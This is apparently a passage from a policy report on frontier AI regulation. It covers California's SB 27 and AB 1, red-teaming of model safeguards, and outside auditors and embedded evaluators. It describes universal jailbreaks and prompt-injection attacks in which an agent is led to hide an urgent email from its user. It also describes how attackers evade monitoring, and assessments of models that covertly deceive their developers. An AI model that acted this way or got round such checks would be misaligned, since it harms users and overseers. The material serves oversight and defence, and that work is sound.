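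State senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December. The bill has no legal force. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would delay some uses of new models from 1 April 2027 at any company that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past year. For a set period after a new model's weights last changed, the company could not use the model to automate frontier AI research, or use its output to materially improve how the company builds frontier models. The company could still train, test or sell the model, or use it for safety and security. The bill leaves the length of the period blank.

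Customers could therefore use a model before the developer's own researchers could use it to build the next one, which reverses the usual order. The delay would also matter more if models improved faster. If the old model made research 1.5 times as fast and the new one made it three times as fast, a 60-day delay in a 90-day cycle would cut the work done by a third, from 270 days' worth to 180.

SB 27 would also cap the share of computing power these companies can use for frontier research. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) adds that Cal OES could further delay or limit the internal use of models that automate research, and that companies would have to report monthly how they divide their computing power.

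Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, which gives their criticisms some weight. Their main criticism is that the delay covers only models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Methods improve so quickly that a new model just below that threshold may outperform the older, larger models that the delay would still allow. A company could therefore do its research with small models and lose little. Start-ups could also use the newest models for AI research without waiting, and the results might reach the developer. Independent checks on the companies' reports would not begin until October 2028, eighteen months after the delay takes effect.

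Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, also endorses SB 27, but says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier because he feared officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks self-improving AI could be less than a year away and that the state has to accept the risk of poor enforcement. The case for the bill depends heavily on such forecasts. If they are wrong, California would be slowing useful research to prevent something that was not imminent.

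A companion bill, AB 1, would close some of the gaps in SB 53 more directly. It would require developers to assess and address severe threats before internal use as well as before release, and would count recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. Congress could stop both bills. Newsweek reports that a bipartisan draft federal law, not yet introduced, would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

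## Red-teaming

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail. The name comes from military exercises, in which a red team plays the enemy. Risk assessments rely on it because a developer can't tell how well its safeguards work without attacking them.

Most red-teaming of frontier models looks for **jailbreaks**, ways of getting a model to give help that its developer meant to block. A **universal jailbreak** works across a wide range of harmful requests, so an attacker can reuse it. Red-teamers also attack AI agents that read emails or web pages for their users. In a **prompt injection**, the attacker plants instructions in that material, and the agent follows them against the user's interests.

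### How it differs from other tests

| Test | Who attacks | What they attack | What counts as a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Staff, hired experts or programs, playing a malicious user | The model and its safeguards | A way to make the model do what its developer meant to prevent |
| Benchmark evaluation | Nobody; the model works through a fixed set of tasks | Nothing | A score |
| Penetration test | Hired security specialists | The company's networks, software and buildings | A way in |
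| Bug bounty | Any outsider who accepts the rules, in return for a reward | Whatever the company lists, which may include a model's safeguards | A flaw that the company accepts as real and new |
| Audit | Nobody; an auditor examines records and practices | Nothing | A failure to meet an obligation |

A cyber range is a simulated network for a model to break into. It usually serves as a capability evaluation rather than red-teaming, because the model is the attacker. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest range that the British institute AISI has built. Finding out whether OpenAI's safeguards would stop a criminal from using the models that way would require an attack on the safeguards themselves.

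### What the law requires

Paragraph 1(a) of *Article 55* of the European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". The testing must aim to identify and mitigate systemic risks, so looking only for rude or embarrassing answers would not be enough. The evaluation as a whole must follow standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Because the duty includes documentation, a company that tested its model for months but kept no records would still be in breach. The article doesn't specify a number of testers, hours or attempts.

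The European Commission's *Recital 114* adds that providers should evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". It also says that the adversarial testing may be internal or independent. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not itself create duties.

Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice accept more detailed conditions. Appendix 3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires them to:

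- match the skill of the people who would misuse the model in the company's own risk scenarios;
- test safeguards under adversarial pressure, in more depth the more the decision to release relies on them;
- use teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, for which the appendix suggests a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field;
- give those teams enough time, computing power and engineering help, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

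The second condition is the most demanding. A company that argues its model is safe only because its filters work has to attack those filters harder than a company whose model lacks the dangerous ability. Under the appendix, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. That period covers designing the test, fixing it, running it and analysing the results, so the attack may take only a small part of it. The lighter tests that signatories run during a model's life need not meet these conditions.

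The Code also uses "red-teaming" to mean security testing. Appendix 4.5 calls for frequent red-teaming of networks and physical access, and for bug bounties on public-facing software. These measures protect the model's weights from theft, but they don't test whether the model will help someone build a weapon.

The American state laws don't mention red-teaming, but they can still make it compulsory by requiring developers to follow their own frameworks. A company must red-team if its framework promises to, or if the framework adopts red-teaming as one of the "industry-consensus best practices" that California's SB 53, in AGORA's copy, requires large developers to address. The New York and Illinois laws work the same way.

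A vague promise to red-team would add little. "We red-team every frontier model before release" is a binding commitment, but a developer could arguably meet it by having two employees test each model for an afternoon.

### An exercise from start to finish

Suppose an invented company wants to release a model that is good at finding flaws in software.

1. **Scope and threat scenario.** The company decides to test whether a criminal with some programming experience could get the model's help in attacking a hospital network.
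2. **Skill and access.** Four security specialists play the criminal. All of them use the interface that customers will use, and two can also see when and why the filters block a request.
3. **Time and budget.** The team has 20 working days and $50,000 worth of computing.
4. **Attack.** The specialists look for new approaches while a program tries thousands of variations on known ones.
5. **Severity grading.** Vague advice in answer to one request is a minor finding. An approach that reliably produces working attack code for most requests is critical.
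6. **Repair.** Engineers retrain the filters and change what the model refuses.
7. **Retest.** The team repeats the attacks that worked, tries new ones on the repaired version, and checks that the hospital's own security staff can still get help.
8. **Report.** Whoever decides on the release learns what the team broke, how long it took, what it failed to break and what it didn't try.

The choice of access in the second step involves a compromise. Testers with only a customer's access face the same obstacles as criminals, but they have 20 days, while criminals will have as long as the model is on sale. Extra access helps make up for the shorter time, but it makes the result harder to interpret, because an outsider might have needed months to find a flaw that the team found by watching the filters.

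AISI's 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for cyberattack misuse shows how a red-teaming exercise can end without a conclusive retest. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agentic tasks. That is a critical finding on the scale above. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented AISI from verifying how well the final setup worked. The model was already available in ChatGPT and to business customers.

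The public therefore knows that an earlier set of safeguards failed and that OpenAI changed it, but AISI could not confirm that the change worked. AISI shares its findings with the developers, as The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes, but it is not a regulator and cannot delay a release to finish a retest.

### Public attack competitions

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public contest with $40,000 in prizes. Participants tried to make 13 models take a harmful action while working as agents. In nearly all of the 41 scenarios, they also tried to keep the user from noticing. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker wins if the assistant marks a message about a critical deadline as read and leaves it out of its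 summary.

The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Every model failed at least some of the time, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5%, a persistent attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 138 independent attempts.

These rates don't predict how often real attacks succeed. Unlike most real attackers, participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. But each attack had only one turn to work, so participants couldn't build up to a harmful action gradually. The organisers also turned off extended reasoning in most of the models. Several companies whose models were tested helped run the contest and write the paper, though participants saw the models under random false names, which made it hard to favour one.

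*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest on the same platform that also paid members of the public to attack AI agents. AISI says this work identified 62,000 vulnerabilities. That total is a poor measure of how secure the agents were because it doesn't include the number of attempts. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that models' general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted the contest's attacks. A developer therefore can't expect its next model to be harder to attack just because it is more capable.

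### How much effort an attack takes

AISI measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. It tested two systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. Its experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the older system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, for the newer one. AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested up to then.

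The 40-fold gain comes from only two systems, so it shows what a developer can achieve, not how fast the industry is improving. AISI attributes such gains mostly to the money and effort companies put into their defences, which have been uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of AISI's red team said one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. A company that reported only the first figure would make its model seem much harder to break than it is on those other subjects.

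The tester got the ten-minute result by using a weakness that was already public, whereas the newer system required a new attack. Hours of expert effort therefore measure how much work the first attacker has to do. If that person publishes the method, others can repeat the attack with almost no effort until the developer fixes the flaw.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, expresses the effort in dollars. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues ran the same 1,500 attacks on four leading models in summer 2026. The attacks sought help with threats in five domains, which were chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in one of these domains. A program assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random from a stock of known techniques, and an experienced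 red-teamer assembled the other 500 from the same stock.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

A terrorist who doesn't care which model helps can use whichever is easiest to break. Strong safeguards on Claude do little to stop someone who can switch to Grok, unless Claude has dangerous abilities that Grok lacks.

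The automatic graders were a weak point in this test. People checked a sample of 600 answers and found that the graders had missed 24% of the real successes, and a third of those in biology. If that rate held for every biology attack, an attack that always worked would score about 67%, too low to count as universal. The test found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models in the table. The grading may be part of the reason, although the same graders found ten on an older version of Grok.

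### People against programs

Human judgement also made a large difference in the FAR.AI tests. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The two methods still produced similar rankings of which domains were weakest on which model, with a rank correlation of 0.93. A developer could therefore use a cheap random search to locate weak safeguards, then pay experts to measure the severity of the weaknesses. However, the comparison rests on a single red-teamer, and because a program ran both sets of attacks, it measures skill in choosing attacks more than skill in carrying them out.

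Human and automated red-teaming are hard to compare fairly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested both against the same kind of defences, but the human competitors had to get the agent to complete the user's task as well as the attacker's. The automated attacks needed only the attacker's task to be completed, so the raw success rates aren't comparable.

Automated red-teaming now does more than replace experts at lower cost. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

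### "Experts failed to break it, so it is safe"

Suppose testers make 1,000 independent attempts to break a model, and none succeeds. If the model fails on a share p of all attempts, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^1000. For a failure rate of 3 in 1,000, that is

0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

If none of 1,000 red-team attempts succeeds, the test rules out success rates above about 3 in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence level, but not lower ones. This follows from the statistical rule of three, which puts the upper bound at roughly 3/n after n attempts with no successes. If the true rate were at that bound, a million attempts by the public would produce about 3,000 successes. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million attempts with no successes.

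Even that calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes that the attempts are independent and that future attackers will resemble the testers. If the 1,000 attempts were 50 ideas with 20 small variations on each, the testers tried only about 50 things, and the bound would be closer to 3/50, or 6% of ideas. Real attackers also learn from each failure and copy what works for others. Once an attacker finds a universal jailbreak, the average failure rate is of little use, because that person's next request will probably succeed too.

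FAR.AI's figure of $14,000 for the two strongest models has the same limitation, because Timm and colleagues calculated it with the rule of three. If the testers had run twice as many attacks and all had failed, the figure would have roughly doubled, even though the models would have been no harder to break. The figure therefore partly measures how long the testers searched. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says the result is "not a certificate of safety".

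Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in Claude Opus 4.8, but their test also left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, which cost more to run. Other testers did use adaptive attacks on that model. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests and found that the model resisted most of them, but that adaptive attacks succeeded on some requests. Attacks that merely disguised the request almost never worked. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different requests and different definitions of success. But a developer that quoted only the first would leave out the attacks most likely to work.

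AISI's experts broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours, but the 1,500 FAR.AI attacks later produced no universal jailbreak. OpenAI's repairs may have worked, or a fixed list of attacks may be less effective than a few determined experts.

In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, the attack success rate stayed roughly constant from beginning to end, which seems to count against the idea that attackers learn. But this rate was an average over hundreds of people who moved between models and scenarios, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Dziemian and colleagues also note that adaptive attacks have easily beaten defences whose designers had reported that no attacks succeeded.

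### Cost and monitoring

A defender of red-teaming can accept all of this and agree that a clean result doesn't prove safety. On this view, red-teaming measures how much effort an attack takes, and making attacks harder is worthwhile because many would-be attackers have little skill or patience. AISI's experts developed their attack in seven hours, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar one.

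A long search for a working attack also gives the developer more chances to notice it. Suppose monitoring has a 2% chance of catching an attacker on each attempt. An attacker who needs five attempts escapes notice about 90% of the time, but one who needs 200 escapes only about 2% of the time (0.98^200). Weak monitoring can therefore be quite effective if the safeguards behind it force attackers to try many times.

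This is a good argument for combining the two defences, but it assumes that attackers search for weaknesses where the developer can see them doing it. They can spread their attempts over many accounts, or practise on another model whose developer isn't watching. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across several families of models, so some of that practice would carry over. The developer also can't monitor attackers who have downloaded the weights. AISI found that open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, are particularly hard to protect, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't repair copies it no longer controls.

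For the argument to hold, the developer must also say how much effort is enough to deter an attacker. Seven hours of an expert's time might deter a bored teenager but would hardly deter a well-funded terrorist group. If a red-team report gives the effort required without naming the attacker it should deter, the decision-maker has to guess whether it is enough.

### What a legal standard could specify

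None of the laws defines how much red-teaming is enough. The simplest rule would set a minimum effort, such as 20 days of testing by a team with certain qualifications. Regulators could easily check compliance, but a company could comply with unimaginative testers and a narrow scope. Requiring a minimum number of attempted attacks would be worse, because a program can generate thousands of nearly identical ones in an afternoon.

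A rule about results would be harder to evade. It might bar the release of any model in which experts can find a universal jailbreak within a certain time. Allowing no successes at all would probably keep every current model off the market, given AISI's record. Under a five-hour limit, the newer of the two systems AISI compared would have passed and the older one would have failed. But the outcome would depend heavily on which experts did the testing, and companies would have a strong reason to prefer experts who work slowly.

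The Code already has a better approach in its rules on theft, which describe the outside attackers that a company's security must take into account. They are a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, with their own infrastructure but no prior access to the company. The Code has no equivalent for misuse, where a signatory must match the attackers in risk scenarios that it writes itself. A regulator could instead describe a standard attacker for each danger, perhaps a biology graduate with $10,000 and three months, and require the company to show that its safeguards would probably hold against that person.

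FAR.AI proposes a lower bar, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires a model to resist known attacks that other developers already defend against. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require this when they buy AI systems. The standard takes few resources to apply, and it is hard to dismiss as technically infeasible because at least two developers' models withstood every attack in its first test. But a company could train its safeguards on the published types of attack and remain vulnerable to others. FAR.AI plans to update the list, but a version written into a statute would soon be out of date.

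Two requirements would fix problems that have already occurred, whichever approach a regulator chose. The company should have to retest the version it releases, which AISI could not confirm had happened for GPT-5.5. It should also have to report the hours, attempts, access and subjects behind each result, including any where testers succeeded in ten minutes. Publishing all of this would show attackers where to start, so some of it should go to the regulator in confidence. New York's office could probably require such figures by rule, while California would need to amend its law.

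## Outside evaluators and auditors

A company that tests its own model also decides what to disclose about the results. Outsiders can check its account in three roles. A **third-party evaluator** tests a model or its safeguards and can establish what the model can do or how hard the safeguards are to break. An **auditor** examines records and practices and can establish whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework. An **embedded assessor** works inside the company with continuing access to its systems and can learn how the company trains, monitors and uses its models between releases.

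Suppose a company's framework promises that outside biologists will test every model before release. The biologists are evaluators, and they find that a new model gives beginners significant help. Months later, an auditor confirms that the test took place on time and that the executive who approved the release had seen the result. The auditor's job does not include judging whether the model was too dangerous to sell. An embedded assessor might have noticed that the company's researchers had used the model for two months before the biologists saw it. If the framework allowed this internal use, the auditor would have no breach to report.

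People use the terms "evaluator" and "auditor" loosely, so it is safer to go by what the outsider does. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, describes a push for mandatory audits "conducted by AI evaluators", and a new California bill calls its embedded assessors "embedded evaluators".

### What California, New York and the EU ask for

California and New York don't require a company to use outside evaluators or auditors, but its framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and check its safeguards. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this "a self-described policy commitment". A large developer's transparency report must also disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and it would apparently be lawful to report that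 they weren't involved at all.

California has twice come close to requiring yearly audits. SB 1047 would have required them starting in 2026, according to LegiPlex, and an earlier version of SB 53 would have required them starting in 2030, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

The EU Code of Practice goes further on evaluation. Its Appendix 3 requires signatories to have qualified, independent outside evaluators assess a model's systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. These evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in evaluating models and adequate information security, and must agree to protect confidential business information.

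The Code makes two exceptions. A signatory does not need outside evaluators for a particular risk if the model is at least as safe in that respect as a suitable reference model. It also does not need them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a company that offers short notice and poor access may easily fail to find one and so qualify for the exception.

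### The Illinois audit

The yearly audit duty in Illinois begins in January 2028 for companies that already count as large. If a company's revenue first passes $500 million during 2028, it counts as large from 1 January 2029, and the duty starts 90 days later, on 1 April.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay the auditor, but no payment may depend on the result. Levi and colleagues add that the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices.

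Auditors can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published under the act. The company controls the conditions of access and may require auditors to read documents on its premises, forbid them to take notes or copies, and bind them to confidentiality. Some of these restrictions are prudent when the documents describe how the company guards its model weights, but an auditor who can't take notes will find it hard to compare hundreds of records.

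The auditor then has to decide whether the company has "substantially complied" with the act, which includes following its own framework. Counting kept commitments would be a poor way to do this. Suppose a company kept 39 of the 40 commitments in its framework. If it finished one routine evaluation three days late, as Anthropic once did under its voluntary policy, most auditors would probably find substantial compliance. If it skipped its only test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, they should not, although the count is the same.

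The report must explain each material deviation and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls, describe the audit's methods, list the staff who worked on it, disclose their conflicts of interest, and carry the lead auditor's signature.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general see the full report on request, whereas Illinois officials receive a redacted report and would presumably have to open an investigation to see the rest. The company must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

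The duty to follow a framework begins on the same day as the audit duty, so an auditor hired that day would have no record of compliance to examine. The first informative reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029. Levi and colleagues suggest that companies hold a trial audit before then.

### California's verifiers, registry and new bill

In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills about the people who check AI systems. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that neither law requires a developer to hire anyone, so the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading.

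SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme in which the state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations". These must show expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing ways to measure them. Working groups will help identify standards, and each organisation must report annually to the agency and the legislature. A developer that uses one gains a modest legal benefit, because the organisation's assessment is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability if someone later sues the developer over harm from its AI, Moses writes.

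CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that under the earliest version of the bill, a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. That would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification and an equally strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The final law offers companies much less, so they have little reason to seek a lenient certifier, but fewer may take part.

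California's AB 1405 requires auditors who check AI systems against state law to register with the state starting in 2029. It also sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Illinois will need its first frontier auditors a year before California begins registering them.

In Executive Order N-9-26, of 18 September 2026, Newsom told state agencies to implement both laws faster. SB 813 gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to act, but Moses gives 1 May 2027 as the date for the criteria, presumably because of the order. In the order, Newsom also asked for recommendations by 16 November on mandatory verification, auditors embedded in companies, and ways to shut down dangerous models.

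The state published its recommendations two days after that deadline. According to the Governor of California, they call for the state, rather than the companies, to set baseline safety standards for all AI developers, with mandatory independent oversight. Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom in January, promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

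A bill, AB 1, followed on 7 December. It would have the state assign embedded evaluators to large frontier developers, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). The bill would count developers as large if they spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, whatever their revenue. According to Mowshowitz, it would also lower the computing threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations, the European figure.

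If the state could assign evaluators, a company would no longer choose who examines it. The state could also act on the evaluators' findings, and Newsweek reports that California's Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. Several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have publicly supported AB 1, though that doesn't commit their employers. California bills usually take effect the following January, so even if AB 1 passes in 2027, its evaluators may not start work before 2028 unless two-thirds of the legislature agrees to treat the bill as urgent.

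### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments, which leading AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported in December that six of the companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work before they know what standard to apply.

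They may not be auditors in the sense used here. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the pledge as one to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", so a company could keep it by paying a laboratory to test its models, without letting anyone check whether it follows its own framework. OpenAI presents its new embedded assessors as a way of meeting its commitments under the Accord, but none of them has the general task of auditing its compliance.

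The Accord probably won't replace the Illinois audit either, because it is a voluntary pledge and imposes no requirements. Illinois can accept compliance with a federal regime in place of its own rules. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the regime must be a law, regulation or guidance document with requirements at least substantially equivalent to the state's, including independent audits.

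### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The case for embedding outside evaluators is that tests of a finished model come too late to catch problems that arise during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, for example on whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, and an evaluator who sees only the model can't check that.

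Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving staff of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, access like that of its own employees. Six METR staff have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can redact some of it.

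METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, shows how much that exception can matter. It examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers advance faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

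OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee level" access in September. The four agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November are narrower, as NPR noted in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce describes its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table sets out the terms of each arrangement. Its OpenAI entries draw partly on the agreements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

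| Assessor | Scope | Access | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments of Anthropic's models and practices | Six staff with employee-like access | No veto; Anthropic may redact non-public information, and METR may disclose this |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports; OpenAI may request redaction of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
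| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study, of monitoring, is planned | Saved versions of the model, and training, testing and monitoring records from that run | Independent publication; OpenAI may redact confidential material and request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks; a handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and safety case documents | Findings on released models only; OpenAI may request redactions |
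| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Staff who analyse the models' internal workings with Goodfire's own tools | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will publish some findings |

Transluce can publish results only about released models, which leaves a large gap. Its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but if that model turned out to deceive its users, the public would not learn this from Transluce. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would still receive the full findings.

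Apollo's agreement with OpenAI limits what it can report from conversations. For example, if an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken claims, but it can also keep a true account unpublished if OpenAI won't confirm it and Apollo can't verify it.

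All these arrangements are new, and OpenAI and Transluce plan a more complete assessment, with deeper access, in early 2027. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential. That right may prove as useful as the findings, because readers who know what an assessor couldn't see are less likely to assume that a problem missing from the report doesn't exist.

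### Who pays and who chooses

The obvious objection is that the company hires its own auditor. Illinois bans financial interests and fees that depend on the result, but a company that dislikes its auditor's report can hire a different firm the next year, so the auditor has a reason to avoid displeasing the company.

An assessor that refuses payment still has a reason to soften its criticism if it hopes to be invited back. Transluce isn't taking money from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace, but OpenAI approves individual Transluce staff members and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce can take disputes to the board committee and will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused.

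In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) compares METR with a financial auditor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic under the rules for accountants.

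Gyges also rejects the comparison Anthropic's Dario Amodei made with supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. A bank can't remove its supervisors, whereas METR's only authority comes from Anthropic, which can withdraw it.

Anthropic could hardly dispute the point about authority, since the arrangement is voluntary. The effect of personal ties is harder to judge. METR was evidently willing to publish a number inconvenient for Anthropic, because its estimate of how much AI was speeding up the company's research seemed to approach the company's own threshold. But readers can't check most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions, so they have to rely on its judgement, and Gyges doubts that this judgement is independent. AB 1 would answer both criticisms better than any voluntary agreement, because the state would choose the evaluators and the company couldn't dismiss them.

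### A small field

Few people can do this work. Latham & Watkins says financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence that Illinois requires. The firm suggests considering companies that already audit cybersecurity. Anthropic has chosen a mix of the consultancy Accenture, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and METR.

The teams are also small for what they have to examine. Apollo's six people will spend four months at OpenAI examining training, testing and internal use. METR is assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI, which lets it compare them, but a mistake in its methods could affect what the public believes about both.

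A small field makes independence harder, since the same people move between companies, evaluators and government. The contributors to the Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues include one person each now at Anthropic, OpenAI, Transluce and California's Office of Emergency Services. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI's rules for its assessors provide for cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts. Long cooling-off periods would worsen the shortage of evaluators, at least at first, but a legal requirement creates steady demand, which gives firms a reason to train people.

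### Auditing without an agreed standard

An expert quoted by CIO Dive said safety auditing works best against a defined set of expectations. Generally accepted auditing standards cover how an Illinois auditor should gather evidence and document a conclusion. They don't specify how much red-teaming is enough or when a capability threshold is too high, so two competent auditors could disagree about the same company.

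Evaluators have begun to agree on the conditions of their work. Transluce will document its pilot using AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard that sets minimum conditions for evaluators' work. This will help readers compare assessments, though the standard doesn't define what makes a model safe. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

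Waiting for a complete standard would also have drawbacks. Illinois auditors must publish their methods and explain material deviations. After a few years, those reports would show which practices are common and where companies fall short, and California's working groups could use them. However, the first auditors' habits could become the standard simply because they came first.

### A clean audit of a weak framework

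An audit that checks a company against its own promises can only be as strict as those promises. ARI observes that SB 53 does not stop a company from writing, in effect, that it does "essentially nothing" about a risk because it considers the risk unimportant. An auditor could then confirm that the company had kept to what it wrote, even though it had done nothing about the risk.

Suppose one company promises four outside tests a year and completes three, while another promises "appropriate" testing and runs one. The first company's audit would list a deviation and the second's might be clean, even though the first ran three times as many tests. Customers who read only the summaries would draw the wrong conclusion, and companies would have another reason to make vague promises.

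A defender of the Illinois audit can reply that it is meant to check whether published promises are true, which outsiders otherwise can't do, and that critics can judge for themselves whether the framework is good. The required assessment of internal controls also gives an auditor some room to report that nobody in the company has the power to carry out its framework. These checks are useful, but they don't remove those reasons. California's November recommendations would address the problem more directly, because an auditor could measure a company against a baseline written by the state.

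## What counts as a reportable incident

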